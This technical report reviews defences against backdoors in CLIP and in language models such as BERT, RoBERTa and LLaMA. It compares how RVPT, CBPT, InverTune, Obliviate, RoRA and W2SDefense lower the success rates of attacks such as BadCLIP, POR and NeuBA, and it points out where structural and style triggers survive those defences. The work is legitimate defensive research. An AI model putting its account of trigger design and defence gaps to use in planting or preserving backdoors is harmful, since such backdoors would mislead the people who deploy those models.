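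The prompts can be more selective in other ways. β and u depend on the attending token, so a token that already carries trigger information may respond to the prompts differently. Those changes also affect the attention scores in later layers, where the ratio of attention between the trigger and the rest of the image can shift. But each layer adds its attention output to the token's existing vector, so reducing attention to the trigger doesn't erase what earlier layers already copied from it. The prompts have to counteract that information with what they add, or change how later layers process it.

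This helps explain why plain prompts did so little. The frozen CLIP already classified ImageNet well, and small adjustments were enough to improve it. The penalty favors larger changes. Luong and Chen's analysis of LoRA raises a similar possibility for language models, that clean tuning fails because its update is too weak. RVPT may succeed partly because it strongly disturbs the deeper layers, and not only because it discards the right features. Replacing the repulsion with an equally large push in a random direction, while keeping the classification loss, would help separate the two explanations.

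### Perturbation resistivity

Zhang and colleagues base their own explanation on a measure they call perturbation resistivity. It is the cosine similarity between the features of an image and those of an altered copy x̃, averaged over many images:

PRₗ = average of cos(hₗ(x), hₗ(x̃)).

A value of 1 means that the alteration didn't change the features' direction. The alterations include the trigger and harmless changes such as noise and blur. Zhang and colleagues think low resistivity means that the encoder records many details that don't help with the task, and that an attacker can exploit this to reshape the embedding.

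This is the measure behind the earlier comparison of CLIP with a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, in which plain prompts left CLIP's deeper layers with low resistivity. RVPT raises it, and ASR falls. (Zhang and colleagues give plain prompts an ASR of 96.66% in their conference slides and 98.14% in the paper, a difference too small to affect the comparison.)

This is a correlation across a handful of models. The ImageNet transformer differs from CLIP in training data and objective as well as resistivity, and RVPT changes many things about the features at once. For the trigger itself, the correlation also follows partly from the definition of resistivity. If adding the trigger barely moves an image's final embedding, the image will usually keep its original label, so high resistivity to the trigger almost implies a low ASR. The results for noise and blur are more informative because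 they didn't have to improve along with ASR.

Resistivity is meaningful only alongside clean accuracy, because an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a resistivity of 1 and still be useless.

Zhang and colleagues also tested RVPT on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that an attacker computes to make a model fail. Accuracy was 4.10% with RVPT and 4.37% without any defence, so RVPT doesn't provide resistance to perturbations in general.

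That result narrows the explanation without refuting it. A feature can help predict the class and still be easy to alter with small changes to the pixels. RVPT keeps such features because the task uses them, and an adversarial attack can target them directly. The attacker fixed the backdoor trigger, however, before the defender trained any prompts. RVPT may therefore suppress the features that the trigger relies on and leave others that an adversarial attack can exploit.

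*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the link between backdoors and sensitivity, though in a different kind of model. In these models, a set of layers called a projector converts features from an image encoder into a form that a language model can use. The paper found that backdoored projectors were substantially more sensitive to bounded perturbations than clean ones. This is a closer comparison than the one between CLIP and an ImageNet transformer, because it is between backdoored and clean versions of the same component.

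It also suggests a different order of cause and effect. In the account behind RVPT, CLIP records too many irrelevant details to begin with, which makes it easy to attack, whereas the sensitivity that Liu and colleagues found could be a result of the poisoning. Both could be true, but sensitivity would be a sign that a particular model has a backdoor only if poisoning causes it.

Liu and colleagues used their finding to build a defence. They restored the weights of the projector's most sensitive output channels to their values before the poisoned fine-tuning, which brought ASR close to zero. This shows that the backdoor depended on those weights. It is weaker evidence that sensitivity was the mechanism, because restoring clean weights also directly undoes part of the poisoning. Someone who has downloaded an infected CLIP and has no clean copy can't use this repair.

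### The result on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that RVPT reduces BadCLIP's ASR from 89.70% to 2.76%, but 89.70% is the ASR after CleanCLIP. The ASR without a defence is 99.83%, so RVPT reduces it by about 97 percentage points and leaves it about 87 points lower than CleanCLIP does.

An ASR of 2.76% is low, but the trigger probably still has some effect. With a thousand classes, a model that spread its mistakes evenly would label at most about 0.1% of images from other classes as bananas.

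Clean accuracy with RVPT is 61.81%, slightly better than the undefended model's 61.33%, so a user who compares the model before and after tuning sees no loss. But plain prompts reach 64.32% with the same labelled images. RVPT is 2.51 points below that, or about 25 more mistakes per thousand clean images. This loss is plausible because the penalty can also push against features that help a little with classification.

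RVPT and CleanCLIP differ in their training data as well as their method. RVPT trains on 16,000 labelled ImageNet images and is then tested on ImageNet, whereas CleanCLIP trains on 250,000 general image-caption pairs from the web. In the full-tuning results given earlier, neither of which used a repelling penalty, training on labelled ImageNet images removed most of BadCLIP's effect, while training on web captions removed very little. Much of CleanCLIP's disadvantage could therefore come from its data.

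*GARD* (2026), a newer defence for CLIP, includes a control that would help here, a comparison on equal training data. The method looks for weaknesses by applying global and local adversarial changes to the model's representations, and it brought ASR below 1% for six attacks on two image encoders. The paper then reran ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune on the same 20,000 ImageNet images that GARD had used, 20 per class, and GARD kept its advantage. This suggests that a defence can gain an advantage from its training method even when its rivals have the same data. RVPT was not included in the rerun, so the result doesn't rank it against GARD, but RVPT uses a similar amount of data, 16 images per class.

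### The penalty or the prompts?

RVPT combines a new loss with a small set of prompt parameters, but the loss can be used without the prompts. Zhang and colleagues also added the loss to full tuning of the image encoder on ImageNet. The table shows BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| What the defender trains | Classification loss only | With the repelling penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deep visual prompts | 98.14 | 2.76 |
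| The whole image encoder | 10.09 | 0 |

When the defender tunes only the prompts, almost all of the drop in attack success comes from the penalty. Full tuning removes most of the attack's success without the penalty, and adding the penalty removes the rest. The choice of which parameters to tune therefore matters a great deal with the classification loss alone, but very little once the defender adds the penalty.

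The two rows don't isolate the effect of training more parameters, because full tuning also used much more labelled data and replaced the captions with a linear layer. Still, full tuning with the penalty gave the lowest ASR of all, which is evidence against the idea that RVPT works because it trains so few parameters. Prompts give a slightly higher ASR, but they need less data and computation and leave the downloaded weights unchanged. As with any method that freezes the base, they suppress the backdoor without erasing it.

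### Choosing the settings

The weight α controls the trade-off between protection and clean accuracy, and at α = 0 RVPT becomes plain prompt tuning. Because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, the penalty at α = 2 changes an image's loss by at most 2 in either direction. The classification loss has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the penalty when an image is badly misclassified.

A defender without the trigger can't measure ASR, and so can't use it to choose α. The defender can measure clean accuracy and the average similarity R during training, but a low R shows only that the features of clean images have changed. The defender can also measure resistivity to noise and blur, which rose as ASR fell in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. A failure to improve resistivity could be a warning sign, but the result on adversarial examples is a reason not to treat a good score as proof of safety.

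With n prompts per layer starting after layer D, the number of trained parameters is 768 × n × (12 − D). Starting at the first layer with 50 prompts would take 460,800 parameters, a third more than RVPT uses. It would also let the prompts interfere with the trigger before the first three layers had spread it to other tokens. But Zhang and colleagues found the low resistivity in the deeper layers, so by their explanation those are the layers that need to change.

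The same prompt length can affect two encoders differently. ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 patches and adds a class token, so 50 prompts make up half of the tokens in a layer. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches, so the same 50 prompts make up only a fifth. If the prompts and the image tokens had similar attention scores, the prompts would receive about the same shares of the attention. Someone who moves RVPT to a different encoder should therefore recheck the prompt length and α, even if the layers have the same width.

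### The cost of tuning and use

RVPT took 45 minutes to train, compared with almost four hours for CleanCLIP. This roughly fivefold speedup is smaller than might be expected, given that RVPT uses 6.4% as many training examples and trains 0.27% of the parameters. RVPT goes through its 16,000 images 50 times, for a total of 800,000 image presentations, each of which also needs a reference pass. Training few parameters also saves much less computation than memory and storage. To update the prompts at layer 4, for example, training must still carry gradients back through all the layers above it, although their weights don't change.

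The prompts could also slow the model down in use. A simple implementation doubles the number of tokens in nine of the twelve layers. Most of the extra work is unnecessary if each layer discards the prompts' outputs and the next layer receives a new set of prompts, as in standard deep prompt tuning. The prompts entering a layer are then the same for every image, so a developer can compute their attention keys and values once and store them. Each image token still has to attend to 50 more items.

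### A similar push for text prompts

*BAPLe++* (2026) applies repulsion to text prompts in medical image-and-text models, where the backdoor is in a learned prompt and the frozen model is clean. The defender keeps the suspect prompt as a fixed reference and trains a new one on a small set of clean labelled images. Training pushes the caption embeddings from the new prompt away from those of the old one by increasing their average squared distance,

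D = (1/C) Σₖ ‖t′ₖ − tₖ‖²,

where C is the number of classes, t′ₖ is the caption embedding for class k under the suspect prompt and tₖ is the one under the new prompt. All the embeddings have length 1, so each squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(t′ₖ, tₖ). Increasing D is therefore the same as lowering the average cosine similarity, as RVPT does with image features.

The reference is much more specific in this case. The attacker trained the suspect prompt together with the trigger so that triggered images would match the target class. Moving away from the prompt's caption embeddings therefore means moving away from a known part of the attack. RVPT has to push features away from the whole frozen encoder, which contains the backdoor along with nearly everything the classifier needs. The defender in *BAPLe++* could also discard the infected prompt and start again from a clean model, which someone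 with an infected encoder can't do.

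## Text prompts that redraw the class boundaries

Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT) changes the caption embeddings that CLIP compares with each image and leaves the image embeddings as they are, whereas RVPT changes how the image embeddings form. Under CBPT, a triggered photograph keeps the embedding the attacker gave it, but the embedding of the "banana" caption moves away from it. In *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025), CBPT lowered BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) from 98.81% to 0.54%.

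### Near the target class but apart from it

The method is based on an observation Kong and colleagues made when they plotted the image embeddings of a CLIP model infected with BadCLIP. The trigger moved ordinary images into the region that CLIP assigns to the target class, but they formed a separate cluster from the class's real members. A better-placed boundary could therefore exclude the triggered images and keep the real ones.

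An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how tuning a text prompt can weaken a backdoor. Suppose real bananas have the embedding (1, 0), triggered images (0.8, 0.6) and the banana caption (0.9, 0.44). The caption's cosine similarity is 0.90 with the real bananas and 0.98 with the triggered images. If tuning moves the caption to (0.8, −0.6), its similarity to real bananas falls only to 0.80, while its similarity to triggered images falls to 0.28. If triggered images were also at (1, 0), no caption could separate them from real bananas.

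The plot alone is weak evidence, because Kong and colleagues made it with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort the distances between clusters. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantified the separation, using "mushroom" as the target class. At most 0.1% of triggered images lay nearest to the target class, about the rate expected by chance among a thousand classes. This held for three attacks, including BadCLIP, on two image encoders.

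Sun and colleagues also found that triggers moved images only 3 to 6% towards the target class, and that BadCLIP's shift on ViT-B/32 (5.94%) was hardly larger than BadNet's (5.77%). This counts against the earlier suggestion that a linear probe stops BadNet but not BadCLIP because only BadCLIP brings images close to real members of the target class. The direction of the shift may matter more than its size. A linear boundary extends far beyond the images used to fit it, so a triggered image can fall on the banana side and still be far from any real banana image.

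The captions show a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues compared triggered images from ten classes with the ten captions. For the nine classes other than mushroom, the similarity averaged about 0.24 with the mushroom caption and 0.11 with the correct one. At CLIP's maximum scaling factor, that gap makes "mushroom" several hundred thousand times as likely as the true label. To close the gap, a text-side defence has to move the captions a long way relative to the triggered images without harming the classification of clean images.

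### A stand-in trigger for each image

A linear probe also redraws the class boundaries, but it trains only on clean images, which don't show where triggered images lie. CBPT compensates by building stand-ins for the triggered images. *PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) had already used adversarial prompt tuning to remove backdoors from language models with few examples.

Let z(x) be the frozen encoder's embedding of a clean image x with true label y, and tₖ the caption embedding for class k. The inner loop works as follows:

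1. Guess the target. Take the wrong class y′ whose caption is most similar to the image, that is, the class k ≠ y with the highest cos(z(x), tₖ).
2. Choose a real image to aim for. Among the clean images labelled y′, take the one farthest away in the embedding space. Call it x⁺.
3. Add a small perturbation δ to the pixels, and adjust it to minimise

   L_inv(δ) = cos(z(x + δ), z(x)) − cos(z(x + δ), z(x⁺)).

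Minimising L_inv pushes the perturbed image away from the original and towards x⁺. Kong and colleagues use an image as the target instead of the caption for y′ because the prompts start from random values, so the captions are unreliable targets early in training.

The guess in step 1 will usually miss the attacker's target. For a photograph of a terrier, the runner-up is probably another breed of dog. CBPT can still work because it makes a separate guess for every image. Over the whole training set, it perturbs some images towards each class, so it might tune the banana caption on perturbed images of lemons. The guesses also change as the captions change. If this explanation, which is inferred from the procedure, is right, CBPT tightens the boundary of every class without identifying the attacker's target. A target class that is seldom the runner-up would get less protection.

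### Training the captions

The outer loop keeps the perturbed images fixed and trains the prompts. Each class has its own four trainable vectors, placed before the class name in the caption by default. If all classes shared one set, moving the banana caption would move the others too.

Let p(k | x) be the probability that CLIP gives class k for image x. (Kong and colleagues' formula for this probability omits CLIP's scaling factor. The formulas below assume the factor is included, because without it no class out of a thousand could get a probability above 0.7%.) Training combines three losses.

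L_bn = −log p(y | x)

This is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and it protects clean accuracy.

L_adv = −log(1 − p(y′ | x + δ))

This loss penalises the model for assigning the perturbed image to the guessed target. It is 4.6 when the target's probability is 0.99, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. It doesn't favour the true label over any other class, so it would also be low if CLIP now labelled a perturbed image of a terrier as a truck.

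L_align = p(y | x) × (1/n) Σₖ (p(k | x) − p(k | x + δ))²

Here n is the number of classes. Minimizing this loss pushes the probabilities on the perturbed image toward those on the clean one, which restores the right label. CLIP's prediction on the clean image may be wrong, so Kong and colleagues multiply the loss by the probability CLIP gives the true label on that image. A clean image whose true label gets 90% counts nine times as much as one whose true label gets 10%.

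L_align is at most 2/n, where n is the number of classes, because the squared differences between two sets of probabilities sum to at most 2. With a thousand classes that limit is 0.002, so the other two losses will dominate unless L_align gets a large weight.

### Results on ResNet-50

Kong and colleagues tested CBPT on a CLIP model whose image encoder is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The table shows ASR on ImageNet, in per cent. Two of its attack names have not appeared earlier in this report. SIG overlays a wave pattern on the image, and SSBA is another name for ISSBA.

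| Attack | No defence | Full tuning | CleanCLIP | CBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.51 | 43.52 | 19.40 | 0.08 |
| Blended | 97.61 | 19.72 | 8.11 | 0.32 |
| SIG | 77.73 | 35.13 | 18.35 | 0.97 |
| SSBA | 41.66 | 1.72 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| WaNet | 86.00 | 48.50 | 26.47 | 0.35 |
| TrojVQA | 97.86 | 83.08 | 45.78 | 0.27 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 95.68 | 94.44 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 85.17 | 46.76 | 30.46 | 0.39 |

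CBPT has the lowest attack success rate in every row. The SSBA result is the least informative, because full tuning nearly removes that attack too. TrojVQA and BadCLIP are harder to remove, and CBPT's success rates there are 46 and 94 percentage points lower than CleanCLIP's, respectively.

Mean clean accuracy is 58.86% with CBPT and 58.87% without a defence. The largest drop for any one attack is about half a percentage point, on TrojVQA. As with RVPT, the undefended model is a lenient baseline, because plain tuning on the same images might have raised accuracy.

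ASR also doesn't show how a triggered image is classified once it stops being labelled a mushroom. In the ten-class comparison by Sun and colleagues, the correct caption was the most similar one after "mushroom" for seven of the nine other classes. If tuning moved only the mushroom caption away from the triggered images, most of those images would be classified correctly. With a thousand captions, fewer would be, because many more captions would be about as similar to the image as the correct one. Poisoned accuracy would show how many triggered images return to the right class.

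### What the ablations add

After training, the defender can run each caption through the text encoder once and store the output as a fixed list of vectors, one per class, much like a linear probe. Yet a probe trained on clean images left BadCLIP at 99.70% on ViT-B/32. The encoders differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the probe failed mainly because of its training data, not because it couldn't change the image embedding.

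Kong and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that kept the trainable vectors and clean images the same and changed only the perturbed images that stand in for triggered ones. When they aimed each perturbation at the nearest image of the guessed class instead of the farthest, BadCLIP's ASR after tuning was 24.71% instead of 0.54%. This is probably because a perturbed image needs to move only a short way to resemble a nearby one, so tuning doesn't train the prompts on the more distant region where triggered images cluster. Tuning with the weaker stand-ins still reduced the attack's success by about three-quarters.

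Kong and colleagues also varied the number of vectors per class and found that using more lowers clean accuracy. Overfitting would explain this, since each class's vectors are fitted to that class's few images.

Separate vectors make CBPT larger than it first appears. ResNet-50 CLIP represents each caption token as 512 numbers, so ImageNet needs

1,000 classes × 4 tokens × 512 = 2,048,000 trained parameters,

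about six times as many as RVPT. The count grows with the number of classes, while RVPT's does not. For the 37 pet breeds, CBPT would train only 75,776 parameters. The two methods break even at about 169 classes.

### When the stand-in differs from the trigger

Suppose the stand-ins shift image embeddings in direction u and the real trigger shifts them in direction g. If tuning moves the banana caption by −ηu, for some step size η, the caption's dot product with g changes by −η(u·g). Lowering the response to the stand-ins therefore lowers the response to the trigger only when u and g point in roughly the same direction. When they are at right angles, CBPT leaves the response to the trigger unchanged, as ordinary tuning can, and the training losses are no worse.

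Kong and colleagues expect adversarial and triggered images to have similar features, because a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. They cite earlier work in which adversarial perturbations exploited such shortcuts and produced features much like those of triggered images. Sun and colleagues disagree. In their experiments on backdoored CLIP, adversarial and triggered images led to nearly identical predictions but formed separate clusters in the embedding space. They support this with the relative spread of pairwise distances, which doesn't show how far apart the groups are. Their tuning experiments are more convincing evidence that the two kinds of images differ.

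Those experiments use InverTune, the defence that Sun and colleagues propose. It first finds a single perturbation that causes errors on all images, and assumes that the class whose share of predictions rises most is the attacker's target. For BadCLIP, the share of images classified as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. The next step, trigger inversion, reconstructs a trigger as a pattern and a mask that determines where the pattern covers the image. The reconstruction only needs to have the same effect as the original, not look like it, and for BadCLIP it sent 89.72% of images to the target class. Finally, InverTune adjusts a small group of neurons in the encoder until they respond alike to images with and without the reconstructed trigger.

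Sun and colleagues repeated the last step with other stand-ins. BadCLIP's ASR, 98.36% without a defence, fell to

- 54.33% with the single perturbation from the first step;
- 33.42% with perturbations made for each image and aimed at "mushroom";
- 0.49% with the reconstructed trigger.

The middle case is the closest to CBPT and had the advantage of knowing the right target, yet CBPT reaches 0.54% with per-image perturbations. Aiming at distant real images may give better stand-ins than the method Sun and colleagues used, which would fit the nearest-image result. Or moving a caption may not require as exact a stand-in. InverTune has to find the neurons that carry the backdoor, so its stand-in must activate the same ones, whereas a caption only has to move away from the general region of triggered images. Someone who has the real trigger could test the first explanation by measuring the angle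 between u and g under each method.

A wrong guess at the target can also leave the backdoor in place. When Sun and colleagues gave InverTune the label "agaric", a kind of mushroom, ASR still fell to 0.97%, but with "bee", chosen at random, it stayed at 78.88%. A single bad guess affects CBPT less because it makes many guesses.

A reconstructed trigger can also help a defender check whether a model has a backdoor. On a clean CLIP model, the patterns that InverTune reconstructed sent under 0.2% of images to the supposed target, so a single pattern that works on nine images in ten is a strong sign that the model has a backdoor and that the pattern activates it. Per-image adversarial perturbations don't provide this evidence because they fool clean models as well. Using a reconstructed trigger to tune CBPT's captions might combine the advantages of both methods, but it would take more computation.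 InverTune takes about two hours on one graphics card, half of it for the reconstruction.

### Choosing between the image side and the text side

The main practical difference between RVPT and CBPT is which uses of the model they protect. CBPT protects one classifier with a fixed list of classes. A class added later has no tuned caption, and if someone goes back to the plain caption "a photo of a banana", triggered images will match it as before. CBPT does not protect image search with free-text queries or language models that take CLIP's image features as input.

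Learned text prompts can fit new classes poorly even without a backdoor. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), clean CLIP models with learned prompts averaged 82.19% accuracy on classes seen during tuning and 70.29% on unseen ones, though the unseen classes may also have been harder. Those prompts came from CoCoOp, which uses a small network to generate a prompt for each image. CoCoOp can at least apply that prompt to a new class name, whereas CBPT's vectors belong to particular classes.

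RVPT changes the image embedding itself, so a user can compare it with any caption. That doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new classes, since the repulsion may have discarded features needed to recognize them.

| | Image side (RVPT) | Text side (CBPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The inside of nine transformer layers | Gradients at the pixels and at the caption tokens |
| Simulated trigger | None | One perturbation per training image |
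| Main risk | The trigger uses features that the task also needs | The perturbations don't resemble the trigger |
| New classes | Any caption works, with uncertain accuracy | No tuned captions for them |
| Other uses of the image embedding | Changed, so protection is possible | Unchanged, so no protection |
| Parameters for 1,000 classes | 345,600 | About 2 million |
| Cost of training | An extra reference pass per image | Repeated passes to build perturbations, and every caption through the text encoder |
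| Cost in use | 50 more tokens in nine layers | None, once the captions are stored |

The table leaves out the scores because RVPT's main results are for ViT-B/32 and CBPT's are for ResNet-50, so they can't be ranked directly. Changing the encoder alone can alter ASR a great deal. When Sun and colleagues tested PAR, a defence that retrains the whole model, BadCLIP's ASR after the defence was 17.78% on ResNet-50 and 76.37% on ViT-B/32.

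## Adapters, LoRA and prefixes on backdoored language models

After plain LoRA tuning, the word and sentence backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA still worked more than 84% of the time. Two defences, Obliviate and RoRA, keep the base model frozen and strengthen the effect of the added parameters on it. W2SDefense trains the added parameters to imitate a small model that the defender trusts. PSIM and LMSanitator leave the backdoor in place and try to detect the text that triggers it.

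### Larger weights and flatter attention

Obliviate, the method of Kim and colleagues, adds two terms to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ_amp L_amp + λ_reg L_reg.

The first term is

L_amp = −Σₚ ‖Wₚ‖,

where the sum runs over every added matrix Wₚ. Minimising it makes the added weights larger. They start at or near zero, and Kim and colleagues found that under plain tuning they stay much smaller than the frozen weights.

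The second term is

L_reg = Σₕ ‖aₕ‖,

where aₕ lists how much attention the classification token pays to each word of the text in attention head h. (The classifier reads its answer from this token's final value.) The attention in a head sums to 1, so the norm is smallest when every word gets an equal share. With ten words, it is 0.32 for equal shares and 0.91 if one word gets 91% and the others 1% each. Kim and colleagues chose this penalty because trigger words such as "cf" attract far more attention than ordinary words. The clean samples contain no triggers, so the method relies on the model learning to spread its attention over any text.

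L_amp fits the threshold that Luong and Chen derived for LoRA, because a stronger update needs less amplification to outweigh a backdoor. However, L_amp doesn't determine the direction of the update, so the task loss has to.

Kim and colleagues attribute the survival of backdoors to the small number of trained parameters, but their method, Obliviate, is evidence for the rival explanation that the update is too weak. Obliviate trains the same parameters as plain tuning, yet its L_amp loss term alone reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the POR attack from 100% to 5.34% with adapters on film reviews (SST-2).

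### Setting the strength without the trigger

A defender has to choose λ_amp and λ_reg without being able to measure ASR, as with the weight of RVPT's penalty. Kim and colleagues try four values of each, from 0.001 to 0.005 for λ_amp and from 0.01 to 0.05 for λ_reg. They keep the largest values that lower clean accuracy on a validation set by at most 2 points. A defender could set RVPT's weight in the same way.

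This rule finds the strongest defense setting, within the range tried, that keeps task accuracy acceptable. It can't show whether that setting is strong enough to stop the backdoor. The accuracy loss can also exceed 2 points on new data. In one LoRA test, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.56% to 91.65%. Some accuracy is lost even when the downloaded model is clean, as Obliviate lowered SST-2 accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points on clean BERT and RoBERTa models.

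### Results across three kinds of tuning

The table shows the percentage attack success rate on SST-2 for RoBERTa-base, first with plain tuning and then with Obliviate. Kim and colleagues trained on 6,000 clean samples.

| Attack | Adapter | LoRA | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 100 / 5.18 | 100 / 9.04 | 100 / 4.64 |
| NeuBA | 100 / 4.79 | 100 / 8.99 | 99.88 / 8.45 |
| BadPre | 51.22 / 2.75 | 50.87 / 5.09 | 51.32 / 4.29 |
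| Word trigger | 100 / 2.57 | 100 / 2.76 | 100 / 2.08 |
| Writing style | 100 / 14.69 | 100 / 22.37 | 100 / 16.78 |
| Sentence structure | 95.50 / 31.36 | 94.19 / 34.00 | 94.85 / 42.98 |

POR, NeuBA and BadPre are task-agnostic attacks. POR and NeuBA use preset output vectors, while BadPre trains the encoder to predict random words when a trigger is present. In the other three attacks, the attacker knows that the user will classify sentiment.

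BadPre's low ASR of 51% probably reflects Kim and colleagues' scoring rule, which counts a success when any of the six triggers produces a wrong label. If all six push towards the same label, about half the reviews already have that label and can't count as successes. The results on AG News, a set of news articles with four topics, fit this explanation. About three-quarters of those articles would have a different label and could count, and BadPre's ASR there is about 77%.

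Kim and colleagues ran the three task-agnostic attacks with each kind of tuning on SST-2, AG News and a set of offensive messages. Over these 27 combinations, mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 87.4% to 3.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points. For BERT-base, ASR fell by 72.6 points and accuracy by 1.67 points.

Question answering was harder to protect. On SQuAD, where the model has to mark the answer in a passage, POR's trigger lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 63.76 points after plain LoRA tuning. With Obliviate, the drop was 28.84 points for LoRA and 8.92 points for adapters. Kim and colleagues describe the defence as effective on this task, but a LoRA-tuned model would still lose more than a third of its correct answers when the trigger was present.

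### Structural triggers and a loss without a minimum

Obliviate left structural triggers working 31% to 43% of the time. These triggers add no particular word for the attention penalty to suppress, and neither do triggers based on writing style. With LoRA, the style attack still succeeded 99.12% of the time under the attention penalty alone, but only 26.32% of the time under L_amp alone. Rewriting a review to insert a trigger can also make it harder to classify, so some of the remaining successes may be ordinary classification errors.

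L_amp and the attention penalty help against different attacks. With adapters on SST-2, dropping L_amp raised NeuBA's ASR from 4.79% to 40.48%, and dropping the attention penalty raised BadPre's from 2.75% to 13.38%. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has reason to use both.

L_amp has no minimum, because its value keeps falling as the weights grow. Its gradient for a matrix W is −W/‖W‖, which always has length 1, so the push towards larger weights never weakens. The task loss resists growth that harms classification, but not growth that leaves the answers on the training samples unchanged. Kim and colleagues report that training does not converge and that too much of it damages the model. They stop after the usual number of epochs, which is 20 for adapters and prefixes and 30 for LoRA. Most of the protection appears within 10 to 20 epochs. A cap on the norm would prevent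 unbounded growth but add another setting to choose.

### RoRA's three steps

RoRA, which Luong and Chen designed for LoRA, aims to bring the update's scaling factor s above their threshold

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

As before, ρ_bd measures the backdoor's push, and σ_pre and σ_Δ measure the strength of the frozen weights and the update, respectively. The difference ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr measures the part of the update's push that remains when the trigger is present.

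During training, RoRA applies dropout to the frozen matrix W, removing a random tenth of its contributions. The frozen model then can't handle the whole task alone, so the update has to learn more of it. This should raise ρ_cl.

**An orthogonality penalty.** The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ lists the directions in which W acts and how strongly it acts in each. RoRA adds the penalty

Ω = ‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²

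to the loss, with a weight of 10. A and B are the LoRA matrices. The penalty pushes the update away from the directions of W, some of which may respond to the trigger, and so should lower ρ_tr.

After training, RoRA rescales the update in each of the top three layers by s = σ_pre/σ_Δ, where σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the frozen weights and the update. The update can then stretch an input as much as the frozen weights can.

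The orthogonality penalty works as intended only if U and V leave out some of W's directions. If W is square and has full rank, and U and V contain all of its directions, then ‖UᵀB‖ = ‖B‖ and ‖AV‖ = ‖A‖. The penalty becomes ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², which shrinks the update regardless of its direction. No non-zero update can be orthogonal to every direction of W in this case. Luong and Chen's formula uses the full decomposition, so anyone implementing the penalty has to decide how many leading directions to include.

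Rescaling doesn't guarantee success either. Setting s = σ_pre/σ_Δ turns the condition s > s* into ρ_eff > ρ_bd. In the invented example above, RoRA would choose s = 40, which is only half the threshold of 80. Luong and Chen assume that the first two steps bring ρ_eff close to 1, which would make the condition easy to meet, but they infer this from the design rather than measuring it.

### How well RoRA works

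The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent after RoRA. The triggers are the same as in the earlier LoRA results, and so are the datasets, which are SST-2, CR (product reviews) and CoLA (grammatical judgements).

| Model and trigger | SST-2 | CR | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "mn" | 7.48 | 2.70 | 4.85 |
| BERT, sentence | 10.45 | 1.46 | 60.06 |
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 6.49 | 7.28 | 5.69 |
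| RoBERTa, sentence | 17.05 | 4.78 | 74.90 |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 2.31 | 4.37 | 30.24 |

For LLaMA with the trigger sentence, the attack success rate (ASR) after RoRA was 11.88% on SST-2 and 10.19% on CR. For BERT with the trigger "mn" on SST-2, RoRA reduced ASR from 99.70% to 7.48% and slightly raised clean accuracy, from 92.00% to 92.46%. For RoBERTa with the trigger sentence on SST-2, full tuning reached a lower ASR than RoRA, at 9.35%. The RoRA figures are the best of several runs, so a single run will probably do somewhat worse.

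CoLA with the trigger sentence is the clear failure, though the test itself may be part of the reason. The attacker's target is label 0, which in CoLA means ungrammatical. Inserting "I watched this 3D movie" into another sentence can make it ungrammatical, and then the attacker's label is correct. Running the same text through a clean model would show how much of the 60% and 75% comes from the backdoor.

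Luong and Chen also tested two of the steps separately. The table shows ASR on SST-2.

| Model and trigger | Plain LoRA | Dropout only | Orthogonality penalty only | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 99.74 | 10.34 | 13.42 | 6.49 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.09 | 65.68 | 93.84 | 17.05 |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 100 | 22.99 | 77.45 | 2.31 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100 | 12.76 | 98.35 | 11.88 |

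Dropout accounts for most of the improvement in three of the four cases. The penalty alone does not help against the trigger sentence. For RoBERTa with the trigger sentence, neither dropout nor the penalty alone comes close to the full method, so the improvement must come from rescaling or from a combination of steps. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it includes no results for rescaling alone or for dropout and the penalty together without rescaling.

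The defense is sensitive to the dropout rate. For LLaMA with "mn", lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 left ASR at 54.13%, while raising it to 0.3 reduced clean accuracy to 88.63% and sharply increased ASR. A defender could notice the loss of accuracy at 0.3 but could not tell from the clean results that 0.05 was too low. Obliviate's rule of using the largest value that keeps clean accuracy acceptable might help, although nobody has shown that it picks a good dropout rate.

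RoRA also works less reliably with other forms of LoRA. On LLaMA with the trigger sentence, adding RoRA to PiSSA reduced ASR on CR only from 98.75% to 94.39%. Adding it to DoRA left ASR at 75.14% on SST-2. RoRA adds only 6 milliseconds to LLaMA's 84-millisecond training step.

### Learning from a small clean model

W2SDefense, the method in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, starts with a small model that the defender trusts, such as BERT with 110 million parameters from its official source. The defender tunes all of this model, called the teacher, on the clean samples. The infected large model, called the student, then trains LoRA parameters to do three things at once: give the true label, match the teacher's probabilities and match the teacher's features. The loss is

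L = a · CE + b · T² · KL(p_t ‖ p_s) + c · mean(‖h_s − h_t‖²).

CE is the usual classification loss. KL measures how far the student's probabilities p_s are from the teacher's, p_t. Both models divide their scores by a temperature T = 2 before computing the probabilities, which makes the teacher's preferences among the less likely labels more visible. The vectors h_s and h_t are the final features of the student and teacher. The teacher has an extra linear layer that gives its features the same dimension as the student's.

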